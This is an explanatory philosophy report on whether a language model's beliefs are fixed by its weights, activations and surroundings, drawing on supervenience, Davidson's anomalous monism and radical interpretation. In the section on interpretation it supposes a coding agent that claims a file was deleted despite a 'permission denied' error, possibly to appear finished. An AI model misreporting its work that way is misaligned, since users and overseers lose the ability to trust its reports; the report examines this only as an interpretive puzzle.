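# Whether mental-state attributions to language models are fixed by their weights and computations

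## What would it mean for a model's beliefs to be fixed by its weights?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write code or manage files. People describe these models as they describe one another, saying that a model knows the capital of France, wants to please the user, or intends to run the tests before it stops. Such statements are called mental-state attributions. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these attributions are ever literally true, partly because they disagree about which facts about a system would make them true.

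A user asks a coding agent to remove an old report from a folder. The agent issues a delete command, the computer returns a line of text, and the agent writes that the job is done. A colleague who reads the log says, "The model believes the file was deleted." Neither the state of the folder nor the agent's report settles whether the colleague is right, because beliefs can be false and a system can produce a sentence without having the corresponding belief. Something else about the system, or about the system together with its surroundings, has to make the remark true or false. One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Assessing this candidate requires knowing roughly how the program runs and what exactly "fixing" means.

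### How a language model runs

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which carries a number, its weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over a vast body of text, until the network does well at one task. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it has to compute the probability of each possible next token:

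P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, which turns it from a program that continues text into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay the same, and conversations do not change them.

Other things do change from moment to moment. The context is the text that the model has to work on at a particular point, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The network turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists in the light of the other tokens through a mechanism called attention. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the numbers for "it" take up information from "class". These temporary values are the activations. From the last of them the network computes a score z for every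 possible next token, and the scores become probabilities by the rule

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the computation again.

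Besides the network, an agent like the one in the example has tools, databases and sometimes a memory from which software copies notes back into the context. The network only produces text. Other software runs that text as a command on the folder and returns the result as more text.

### Standing beliefs and active judgements

Belief, desire and intention are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. The attitude and the proposition can vary independently. An agent may believe that a file was deleted, suppose so to work out what would follow, or have the file's deletion as a goal. It may also believe the proposition to some degree, such as with a subjective probability of 0.8. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that finding the right concepts inside a network is therefore not enough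 to identify its attitudes. Activity related to files and deletion is compatible with a belief that the file was deleted, a goal of deleting it, or the thought that it must not be deleted.

Chalmers also separates standing ("dispositional") attitudes, which are usually inactive but can become active, from those that are active at a given time ("occurrent"). A sleeping person still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. Someone who looks at a medal table and concludes that France is ahead of Australia makes an active judgement. Chalmers places a neural network's standing attitudes in its weights and its active ones in its activations.

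Locating a model's beliefs in its weights is natural if beliefs are dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, and one's other beliefs, were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so nobody can infer a belief from a single act without assuming something about what the agent desires. But a disposition, unlike an act, can exist while nothing is happening. Even when a model's weights are sitting unused on a disk, it is true that a network running them would answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France.

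### What "fixing" amounts to

The exact notion is supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another set, B, when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. Writing x ≈B y for "x and y are exactly alike in every B-respect", this becomes:

Necessarily, for all x and y: if x ≈B y, then x ≈A y.

A set of properties A supervenes on a base B if any two things alike in B must be alike in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same pattern of colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas, but authorship and price do not, because the copy differs in both. One can test any suspected dependence in the same way, by supposing that the base is duplicated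 and asking whether the other properties must be the same too.

The philosopher Donald Davidson brought the term "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in his 1970 essay "Mental Events". He held that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in a mental one. He later explained that he meant only things within a single possible world, which is a weaker claim than one that compares things across all possible worlds.

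Supervenience is weaker than reduction, the view that beliefs are nothing but certain physical or numerical properties. Reduction entails supervenience, but on most accounts of what reduction requires, supervenience does not entail reduction. For example, two networks with quite different weights might both believe that Paris is the capital of France. No single arrangement of numbers would then be the belief, but an exact copy of either network would still have to share it.

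Supervenience is also not an explanation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, in a passage quoted in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, calls it a "surface" relation, a pattern of variation which suggests that some deeper dependence may account for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives cases with no such dependence. For example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because the sum cannot vary and so cannot vary without the shirt's colour varying too. Similarly, if no model could have beliefs, models could never differ in their beliefs, so their beliefs would supervene on their weights and also on the colour of the server racks. A claim of supervenience alone is therefore not evidence that models have beliefs.

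Finally, A may supervene on B even if nobody can work out A from B. Chalmers points out that we have no complete theory of when a system has a given attitude, so even someone with all the numbers would have no rule for inferring beliefs from them. He adds that there is also a limit in principle, since no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If some attitude depended on such a fact, the computation might fix the attitude without any investigator being able to derive it.

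### Four candidate bases

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* recommends starting with a small base and looking for two things that match in that base but differ in the property at issue. If such a pair exists, the base is too narrow, and one adds facts until no such pair remains. For a language model there are four natural candidates for the base, and each includes everything in the row above it.

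| Base | What it contains | Where two systems alike in it can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The trained numbers, together with the network design they belong to | The text they are processing |
| Running computation | The weights plus context, activations and the results of random sampling | How training arrived at the weights; whether a real folder lies behind the text |
| Computation, history and surroundings | All of the above plus training history, tools, users and the things the text is about | The make of the chips; remote physical facts |
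| All physical facts | Everything physical, everywhere | Nothing physical |

Chalmers gives a similar list: a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history, plus relevant facts about its environment. He counts history among the computational facts, but there is some reason to group it with the environment, since different training runs could in principle produce files with exactly the same numbers. The base is narrow if it includes only the running computation, which is inside the system now, and wide if it also includes history and environment.

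Ordinary properties can have a wide base, one that includes facts about an object's surroundings and history. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of its ink, but its being a dollar also depends on who printed it and where. Externalists think the content of beliefs likewise depends partly on things outside the believer. What counts as outside can depend on what one takes the system to be. A note saved in an agent's memory store is part of the agent all along, but it is outside the network until the software copies it into the context.

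Whatever supervenes on a narrow base also supervenes on any wider base that includes it, so a supervenience claim becomes safer but less informative as the base grows. When the base includes every physical fact about a world, the claim rules out very little. Kim imagined a world that differs from ours only by one extra ammonia molecule in a ring of Saturn. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that world could have no minds in it even if physically identical worlds must be mentally identical, because it is not physically identical to ours. A physicalist about the mind will accept that all physical facts together fix what a model believes, if it believes anything, so the useful question is what the smallest sufficient base is.

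### One weights file, two contexts

Suppose a company runs the same weights in two conversations at once. In the first, the success run, the context contains a command to delete a report, followed by a folder listing without the report. In the second, the failure run, the same command is followed by the message "permission denied" and a listing that still includes the report. When the user asks whether the report is still in the folder, the model answers no in the success run and yes in the failure run.

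Suppose also that these answers express active judgements. Then the model makes different judgements in the two runs, although its weights are the same. Supervenience on the weights rules out even one such pair, so the weights alone do not fix active judgements. The activations do differ between the runs, as one would expect if judgements depend on the activations.

A sceptic can resist by denying that either run judges anything, which leaves no difference in judgement to explain. One can also insist that the believer is the model itself, of which there is only one, but then a single subject judges both that the report is gone and that it is not. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats models as abstract objects that need not exist anywhere in the world, and favours the view that the individual is the model as it runs on a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language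 Models*, likewise identifies the conversational partner with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. On either proposal, the example contains two subjects with the same weights, so there is no contradiction.

The success run and the failure run also use the same function f, which takes any context to the probabilities of the next token. The weights and the network design determine f by arithmetic alone. The two runs feed different contexts into f, but in both, the model is disposed to conclude that a file is gone when a listing lacks it, and it would answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France. If a standing belief is a pattern of this kind across many possible contexts, it is a property of f, so two systems with the same weights and design have the same standing beliefs.

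The argument is valid, but it assumes that such patterns are all there is to a standing belief. An externalist will say that the pattern leaves out what the belief is about. Another difficulty is that on some questions a model's verdict changes with the wording of the prompt. Chalmers takes this to suggest that the model makes different judgements on different occasions, without any stable belief behind them. The weights fix this varying pattern too, but that doesn't settle whether the pattern counts as a belief.

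Chalmers's division also needs a qualification for beliefs that come from the conversation. Forty messages later, the success run may be working on a spreadsheet, and its current step may have nothing to do with the report. If asked, it will probably still answer that the report is gone. This looks like a standing belief, inactive but available for use. It is not in the weights, since the failure run has the same weights and lacks the belief. It depends on the earlier text and on the values the network computed from that text. The weights may fix the standing beliefs that training instilled, but for those acquired during the conversation, the base has to include the context.

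Beliefs can also shift within a single run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer one hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and ask whether it lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find this description useful for highly capable models, and they offer ways to study how such beliefs develop while an instance reasons. The weights don't change while it reasons, so any such development is a change in belief without a change in weights. However, Smolin and Wilder judge the description by whether it helps predict responses, which won't be enough for someone who thinks belief requires a particular sort of inner state.

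Because outputs are sampled at random, two runs with the same weights and the same context can give different answers. If the log in the context breaks off before the computer has replied, the network might give a probability of 0.6 to an answer that the file is gone and 0.4 to an answer that it is still there, and each run might draw a different answer. Up to the draw, the computations match, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An observer who concludes from the answers that only one run had already judged the file gone is therefore attributing different judgements to matching computations. Unless a difference in the runs' history or surroundings accounts for this, the observer is wrong about at least one run. After the draw, the chosen words enter the context and affect later activations, so the runs may really come to differ in what they judge.

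### Fixed, uniquely fixed, and found out

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis described the problem of interpreting a person, whom he named Karl: given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Chalmers applies this to machines, taking the computational and environmental facts as given. Comparing interpretation to solving an equation helps separate three questions that discussions of language models tend to conflate: whether the facts fix the solutions, whether there is only one solution, and whether anyone has found it. The equation x² = 9 fixes its solutions, so anyone who writes it down gets the same ones, but there are two of them, 3 and −3. Another equation might have exactly one solution that nobody has yet managed to compute.

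A model's attitudes supervene on the facts in the base if runs alike in all those facts must have the same attitudes. A duplicate of the success run, for example, would have to believe whatever the success run believes. The facts could fix a model's attitudes in this sense without fixing them uniquely. Suppose two complete interpretations of the success run fit every fact equally well. On one, the run believes the file is gone and wants to report accurately. On the other, it has no view about the file and wants only to produce the closing line that users expect. Both interpretations would fit the duplicate equally well too, so supervenience would hold even though there would be no single right answer to what the run believes.

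Observers can infer what an animal believes from its behaviour because they can safely assume drives such as feeding and fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, so a given piece of behaviour fits many combinations of the two. Suppose the failure run says that the report is gone, although its log contains an error message. It may have misread the log, or it may have registered the error correctly and pursued the goal of appearing finished. The transcript fits both accounts, but the activations may favour one of them, and so may the agent's next move, such as a second attempt at the deletion. A verdict based on this evidence can be justified for now and still be withdrawn when more evidence comes in. This uncertainty does not imply that the run lacks a definite belief. A complete record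 of the computation would not by itself remove the uncertainty either. Developers can know almost everything a network computes, far more than anyone knows about a living brain, but Chalmers in 2025 still knew of no broad and reliable technique for turning that knowledge into a list of the system's attitudes.

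## How can beliefs depend on physical facts without strict laws?

Developers can know every number in a network and still have no rule for working out its beliefs from those numbers. Donald Davidson thought that people are in a similar position with each other, and that no progress in science would change this. In his view, a person's beliefs cannot vary without some physical variation, but no strict law connects the two. A strict law is one without exceptions or "other things being equal" clauses. He called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that every mental event is a physical event, and anomalous because it holds that mental terms appear in no strict law.

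### Three principles that seem to clash

Davidson's *Mental Events* starts from three principles. The first, the interaction principle, is that at least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. Whoever sank the battleship *Bismarck* moved his body because of what he had perceived, judged and decided. In the other direction, a ship coming into view causes a lookout to believe that a ship is approaching. If a coding agent has attitudes, the message "permission denied" may cause it to judge that the report it tried to delete is still in its folder, and this judgement may cause it to send a second delete command.

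The cause-law principle is that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. A strict law may be probabilistic, but it must include every condition that could make a difference, so that only chance can explain why an effect fails to occur. Julie Yoo's handbook entry *Anomalous Monism* adds that a strict law must belong to a theory that is closed and comprehensive. Davidson would therefore not count "All men are mortal" as a strict law, even though it has no exceptions. A theory is closed if nothing outside its subject matter affects the events it deals with, and comprehensive if its laws cover all of those events. Biology is not closed, since a rockfall can kill a healthy animal. Only a finished physics seems likely to be both closed and comprehensive.

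The anomalism principle is that there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Suppose that the error message causes the agent's judgement. The cause-law principle then implies that a strict law covers the two events. That law would presumably have the form "whenever an event of physical kind P occurs, an event of mental kind M follows", but according to the anomalism principle, no strict law has that form.

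Davidson argues that one event causes another however they are described, but that a law applies to events only under particular descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, although no law connects newsworthiness with collapsing bridges. The cause-law principle requires only that a strict law link a cause and its effect under some descriptions, which need not be "error message" and "judgement that the report is still there".

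The identity of mental and physical events then follows in four steps:

1. A mental event m causes a physical event p.
2. By the cause-law principle, m and p have descriptions under which a strict law covers them.
3. Strict laws contain no mental terms, and only physics can supply such laws, so these descriptions are physical.
4. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so m is a physical event.

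The same reasoning works when p causes m. The identities it establishes hold between particular events, not kinds of event. When two people judge that it is raining, each judgement is a physical event, but the two events may have no interesting physical feature in common. We can also know that a judgement is a physical event without knowing which one. Earlier defenders of mind-brain identity expected to discover laws first, such as a law linking pain to a type of brain state, and to infer the identities from them. Davidson's argument instead relies on the premise that there are no such laws.

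The argument's least secure premise is the cause-law principle, which Davidson assumed without argument in 1970. In 1995 he argued that the concept of a physical object is the concept of something whose changes are governed by laws, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that laws with exceptions would serve that purpose equally well. Hemmo and Shenker, in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, treat the theory as a model in the logician's sense, a description of a world in which all the assumptions hold. Such a model shows that the principles are consistent, but not that they are true. They also argue that the position is unstable because, once its account of descriptions is filled in, it becomes either an identity between mental and physical kinds or a form of dualism.

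### Why mental terms resist strict laws

Davidson conceded that his arguments for the anomalism principle did not amount to a proof. His evidence begins with the failure of attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked whether there is. This works only if he understands English, means to answer, and takes the sounds as a question. Each condition we add to fix the definition is itself mental, and Davidson saw no point at which we could stop adding them.

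Generalisations that stay within psychology are not strict either. People who believe one thing, and believe that it entails another, usually believe the second thing too, but Yoo points out that a tired or distracted person may fail to draw the conclusion. Psychology is also not a closed system, because a physical event such as a blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought. Davidson was happy to use such generalisations as rules of thumb. He thought that they often give good reason to believe there is an underlying strict law, which we could state only in a different vocabulary.

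Davidson explained the mismatch between the mental and physical vocabularies by a comparison with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. Someone who seemed to observe an exception would question the ruler, or ask whether the rods had bent, because lengths can't be assigned without this principle. Attributing beliefs depends on a different principle, that a believer's attitudes must make reasonable sense together, which physical description does not require. Davidson concluded that a fixed formula for deriving beliefs from physical states would separate the attribution of beliefs from the standard it has to meet.

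Kim reconstructed Davidson's argument as a conflict between two ways of attributing beliefs. On his reading, if a law let us attribute a belief on physical grounds alone, the attribution might make no sense of the person. But as several critics cited by Yoo reply, such attributions might also always make sense of the person. Two methods can rest on different principles and still agree in every case, and nothing in Davidson's argument rules this out. At most, his argument shows that we should not expect a strict law, and would have trouble recognising one as a law about belief if we found it.

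### Dependence without reduction

So far the theory allows mental characteristics to be distributed at random over physical ones, even though each mental event is a physical event. Davidson ruled this out by adding supervenience. He wrote in 1970 that no two events can be "alike in all physical respects but differing in some mental respect", and that an object cannot change mentally without changing physically.

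Davidson used a result of the logician Alfred Tarski to illustrate how this dependence can hold without reduction. In a formal language with enough arithmetic to describe its own grammar, two sentences with the same symbols in the same order are the same sentence, so they cannot differ in truth. Yet Tarski proved that, if the language is consistent, no formula in it applies to all and only its true sentences. So truth can depend on a sentence's form even though no grammatical test picks out the true sentences. Davidson warned against taking the comparison too far, because he had no corresponding proof about the mind. He allowed that some physical description might happen to fit all and only the events of a given mental kind, but denied that we could ever have reason to treat the match as a law.

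In 1995 he reversed the wording: if two events differ in a mental property, they "fail to share at least one physical property". This version makes it clearer that the physical difference need not be the same each time, but it is logically equivalent to the first, just as "no smoke without fire" is equivalent to "where there is no fire, there is no smoke".

Davidson asserted supervenience with very little argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and the Explanatory Primacy of the Physical* suggests an argument he could have given. Knowing that someone wants to stay dry, we predict that she will open her umbrella. Physics, applied to the particles in her body, would predict the same event under another description. Such predictions agree countless times a day, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if mental and physical properties were unrelated. This is a good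 reason to believe in some dependence, but not in an exceptionless one, since a dependence with occasional failures would also make the agreement unsurprising.

He also settled for a weak form of the claim. The difference between the weak and strong forms lies in which pairs of things they compare:

Weak: for every possible world w, and all x and y in w, if x and y are physically alike, they are mentally alike.

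Under strong supervenience, any two things that are physically alike are also mentally alike, whether they are in the same possible world or different ones.

Suppose a run of a language model judges that a file is gone. Weak supervenience allows an exact physical duplicate of the run in another possible world to judge that the file is still there, or to judge nothing, as long as any other duplicates in that world do the same. This is too weak for most people who say that the physical facts fix what a system believes.

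The philosopher Simon Blackburn found weak supervenience puzzling for another reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. If a physical state can come with a certain belief in one world and without it in another, it is hard to see what prevents both cases from occurring in a single world. Strong supervenience avoids this puzzle because it rules out such differences between worlds.

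### The charge of inconsistency

Any event that is a judgement that the report is gone (M) has a complete physical description (P). Supervenience implies that every event that fits P is also such a judgement, so the physical-to-mental generalisation P → M has no exceptions. If judgements of this kind also occur with other physical descriptions, there are more generalisations, P₁ → M, P₂ → M and so on. Davidson's principle of anomalism was supposed to rule out exceptionless generalisations like these.

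Whether P → M is a law depends on how strong the supervenience is. Davidson required a law to support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Under weak supervenience, P → M is true of the actual world but gives no such support, because P might have come with some other judgement, or with none. P → M is then an exceptionless truth but not a law, and Davidson explicitly allows such truths in his 1970 essay. Under strong supervenience, P makes M unavoidable, and the generalisation looks very much like a law. Kim is often credited with the dilemma that the weak version doesn't explain how the mental depends on the physical, while the strong version contradicts anomalous monism. In *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, McLaughlin (2015) argues that this is a false dilemma, but adds that a related one remains unresolved.

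William Child proposed a way to defend a dependence stronger than the weak version without strict laws. He argued that a complete physical description of a person's state is so detailed that it may only ever apply once. Laws have to be general, since we confirm them by finding further instances, so a connection that occurs only once is not a law. But strict laws of any kind have to include every condition that might interfere, so most of them will also be too unwieldy to apply often, and a connection with a single instance would still explain that instance. Yoo adds that a dependence made up of such one-off connections would have very little significance.

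Cynthia and Graham Macdonald accepted that the laws exist but pointed out that nobody can state them. Davidson had denied that there are laws by which mental events "can be predicted and explained", and nobody can predict anything with a law they cannot state. This reply depends on what "can" means. If it means what human beings can do at present, anomalism is a claim about our ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the view that we may regard ourselves as free so long as we do not know what we will choose, even if our choices are already determined. Davidson had meant to describe how the mental and the physical are related, and our ignorance does not affect that relation.

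In 1993 Davidson himself suggested that mental properties depend on physical ones only other things being equal. This is plausible for the connections that scientists study. Activity in a certain brain region, for example, may accompany an expectation of rain in most people on most occasions, but not after an injury. The generalisation behind the charge of inconsistency, however, starts from a complete physical description. If two events are alike in every physical respect, the only other things that could be unequal are non-physical, and a physicalist does not believe in those. The qualification therefore suits rules about parts of a system but does not weaken the generalisation about complete physical duplicates.

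### Running the same program twice

Davidson, Child and the Macdonalds wrote about people. This report extends their dispute to language models, which present a case that does not arise for people.

A programmer can come close to restoring a language model to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a brain. A number called the seed determines the random draws that select each token. If two runs use the same weights, software, context and seed, and the machine performs its arithmetic in the same order, they will produce the same activations and the same words.

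The physical events are still not exact duplicates, because the chip may be warmer the second time and different electrons flow through it. So Child's point about complete physical descriptions applies to computers as well as brains. But if a model's judgements supervene on the running computation, nobody needs the complete physical description. A programmer can produce as many instances as they like of the generalisation "every run with C judges that the report is gone", so it can't be dismissed as a one-off. The Macdonalds' reply is also weaker here, because C is a set of files that anyone with access can copy.

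Developers could not discover such a generalisation by rerunning the model, however. Ten thousand reruns would confirm that C leads to certain activations and to the words "the report is gone", but they would add no evidence about the judgement, because each repeats the first run exactly. An observer who misinterpreted the first run would misinterpret the others in the same way. To find out whether the model judges that the report is gone, she has to change something, such as the wording of the question or the contents of the folder listing, and then the conditions are no longer C.

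The connection between C and the output is not a strict law either. The network's function assigns one set of probabilities to each context and, together with the seed, determines the next token. It has no exceptions, but it is mathematics and doesn't describe any event. A statement about what a machine does, such as "whenever this server runs C, it prints these words", has exceptions because a stray particle may flip a bit in memory, the power may fail, or a chip may overheat. The terms that describe the program don't cover these failures, so listing the exceptions would require terms from physics, such as voltage and temperature. Davidson said the same about rules of thumb in psychology. Computation is not a closed domain, and a generalisation about it is strict only if it becomes a generalisation about physics.

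In 1999, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that the strict laws covering an action would describe the forces and matter in a region far larger than the agent. For a server, that region would have to include at least the cooling system, the power supply and anything that might reach the chip while the program is running.

We can avoid some exceptions by counting only runs in which the hardware works. "Every run that correctly carries out C judges that the report is gone" has no exceptions due to broken chips, because "correctly" excludes them. If judgements supervene on the computation, the statement may well be true without exception. It resembles what the philosopher Robert Cummins called an instantiation law, which states that anything with certain parts in a certain arrangement has a certain property. For example, an atom with a certain structure is thereby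 an atom of oxygen. Such a law specifies what makes something oxygen, or a judgement, but not what will happen next, so it cannot be the strict causal law that Davidson's cause-law principle requires.

Philosophers disagree about how seriously instantiation laws would threaten anomalous monism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louise Antony takes their possibility as a reason to reject the claim that no laws connect the mental and the physical. Nick Zangwill considers a related class of laws, which mix causal information with information about what makes a system have a property. He thinks these laws are compatible with the spirit of Davidson's view, because they would explain little and might each cover only one actual case. The second reason doesn't hold for language models, since C can recur. The first still applies, because a law that mentions several hundred billion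 weights, one context and one seed would not cover what the model judges when the user adds a comma to the question.

A model's beliefs could depend on its computation without exception even if every usable rule about them were rough. Suppose engineers find a pattern of activations that nearly always accompanies the judgement that a file is gone. The pattern is only part of the computation, and the rest may affect whether the model is making that judgement, for example when it is writing a story about a lost file. Such rules hold other things being equal, as Davidson said in 1993, and that is no objection to using them.

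### Does a complete computational explanation leave belief nothing to do?

If every mental event is also a physical event, and physics explains every physical event, mental properties can seem to have no effects. The philosopher Ted Honderich compared them to the colour of green pears on a grocer's scale. The pears move the pointer because of their weight, not their colour. Kim's general version of this objection is the exclusion problem. If an event has a mental property M and a physical property P, and a strict law connects P with the effect, then P is sufficient for the effect, which seems to leave M no causal role.

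Davidson's first response was that properties do not cause anything. Causation is a relation between two events, and in his view "there is no room" for a further relation in which one event causes another *as* a mental event or *as* a physical one. On its own, this response is hard to accept, because everyone understands what it means to say that the pears moved the pointer because of their weight and not their colour. Yoo describes a rejoinder by Brian McLaughlin that accounts for this. McLaughlin holds that we can ask what makes it true that one event caused another without supposing that facts or properties are causes.

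He also argued from supervenience that mental properties affect what an event causes. A difference in mental properties requires a difference in physical properties, and physical properties affect what an event causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this gets the order of dependence backwards, because if the mental difference exists because of the physical one, the physical difference still does all the causing.

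His better answer is that different descriptions of an event answer different questions. When a woman waves to a friend across the street, the activity of her nerves and muscles explains why her hand goes up and down, but not why she is greeting someone. Her desire to greet him explains that. Even with Honderich's pears, what counts as relevant depends on what we want explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience* points out that the colour of the fruit doesn't affect the scale's reading but may be what caught a customer's eye.

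Davidson's division between two kinds of question leaves some cases unsettled, because it does not show how a reason can explain a plain physical fact. For example, a decision to drink seems to explain why a glass moved through the air, and the glass's movement is neither an action nor a thought. The division also depends on there being actions to explain. Nobody seriously doubts this about people, but it is part of the dispute about language models. Someone who thinks the agent only produced a string of characters, and did not try to delete a file, will not think the computational explanation leaves a question unanswered.

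The exclusion problem also arises in current arguments about AI. Critics of attributing beliefs to language models often say that a model is "just" predicting the next token or multiplying matrices. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for instance, has called such a model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls one common form of this reasoning the architectural redundancy argument, according to which descriptions in terms of beliefs are superfluous because a complete description of the algorithm accounts for what the model does.

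Shevlin replies with the levels of analysis that the cognitive scientist David Marr set out in 1982. One can describe an information-processing system by what it is for, by the procedure it follows, and by the physical parts that carry it out. The human sense of temperature, for example, serves to detect whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. It does so by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and the signals travel from nerves in the skin through the spinal cord to the brain. These accounts are compatible, so even a complete account of the nerves gives no reason to reject the other two. If a lower-level explanation did make higher ones redundant, neuroscience would be as good a reason to deny that humans have beliefs as matrix multiplication is to deny that models have them.

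The reply shows that "there are no beliefs" does not follow from "there is a complete algorithm", but, as Shevlin recognises, it does not show that models have beliefs. A thermostat also has a purpose, a procedure and physical parts, and Marr's scheme has no separate level for belief. Describing a system in terms of belief is justified only if it clarifies something that the lower-level descriptions leave obscure. For example, a coding agent might retry a deletion whenever it has evidence that the file remains, whether from an error code, a folder listing or a user's complaint. "It believes the file is still there" then describes what these cases have in common. The calculations differ from case to case, and listing them would not make the common factor easy to see.

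Lower-level facts can still count against an attribution, depending on the concept. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they can perform tasks that other people solve by picturing objects rotating. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery, because the concept of imagery includes something about how the task gets done. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and suggests that belief and desire are comparatively shallow, meaning that they apply more or less regardless of a system's inner workings. Philosophers who think that belief requires a particular kind of inner state would disagree, and on their view the details of the computation could rule out an attribution.

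Shevlin takes another worry more seriously. Language models learn from human writing, in which people constantly mention what they think and want. This already explains why a model says "I believe" or "I am happy", whether or not it has any such state. Marr's levels don't resolve the worry, because this is a competing explanation of how the words came about, not a lower-level description of the same process. The explanation applies less easily to people, who learn their concepts by dealing with the world and with one another. The worry weakens a model's remarks about itself as evidence of its mental states. It has less force when the evidence for a coding agent's belief is that its commands change when the contents of the folder change.

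## How are beliefs worked out from evidence, and why does the result stay revisable?

An observer who sees a coding agent repeat a delete command may conclude that it believes the file is still there. In doing so, she assumes that she understands the agent's words and that it wants the file gone. Davidson asked what could justify such a conclusion for someone who made no such assumptions. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and at first knows nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Her task, radical interpretation, is adapted from the work of Davidson's mentor W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist compiling a translation manual by watching the speakers of such a language.

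Davidson at first held that we engage in radical interpretation whenever we understand anyone, including our neighbours. Ellis notes in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson later gave up this view and treated radical interpretation as a thought experiment, meant to show how beliefs, desires and meanings depend on one another.

### From sentences held true to a theory

Suppose a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". His remark depends on both what the word means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If she knew that the word meant "rabbit", she could infer that he believes there is a rabbit nearby, and if she knew that he believed this, she could guess what the word means.

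Davidson allows the interpreter to start with one piece of psychological evidence, namely which sentences the speaker holds true. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), he argues that this doesn't beg the question, since she can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what he means by it or which belief lies behind it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this hard to justify, because holding a sentence true is already an attitude and he sees no reason why it should be easier to observe than others. The doubt is more serious with a chatbot, which may print the same sentence as an answer, as a line of dialogue in a story, or as an example of a mistake.

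With that allowance made, the procedure runs roughly as follows in Kirk Ludwig's *Donald Davidson* (2011):

1. The interpreter records when the speaker holds each sentence true and looks for regularities. He holds "Gavagai" true when a rabbit is in view, and not otherwise.
2. She assumes that his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. On these occasions, then, he believes that a rabbit is in view.
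3. She infers, for the time being, that "Gavagai" is true when he says it if and only if a rabbit is in view.
4. She divides his sentences into words and looks for rules about the words that yield the right conditions for all the sentences she has heard.
5. The rules also cover sentences she hasn't heard. She predicts when he will hold those true, and where a prediction fails she changes the rules or the beliefs she has attributed to him.

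The second step applies the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to find the subject largely consistent and largely right. By holding the subject's beliefs fixed, the interpreter can work out what the subject's words mean. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas observe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that "right" can only mean right from the interpreter's standpoint.

The rules in the fourth step make up a theory of truth for the language. Ludwig gives a small one for a fragment of French, which includes these rules:

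- "Jean" refers to John, and "Marie" refers to Mary.
- A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person named is sleeping.
- A name followed by "aime" and a second name is true if and only if the first person loves the second.

It follows that "Marie aime Jean" is true if and only if Mary loves John, even if the interpreter has never heard the sentence. With a rule for "et" ("and") added, a few lines cover an unlimited number of sentences.

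The interpreter has to test such a theory as a whole, because a truth condition for a single sentence can be correct without giving the sentence's meaning. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" means that snow is white. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is also correct that the sentence is true if and only if grass is green. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rules behind this second condition would soon fail for other sentences. If they connect "Schnee" with grass, they cannot explain why speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee" ("That is snow").

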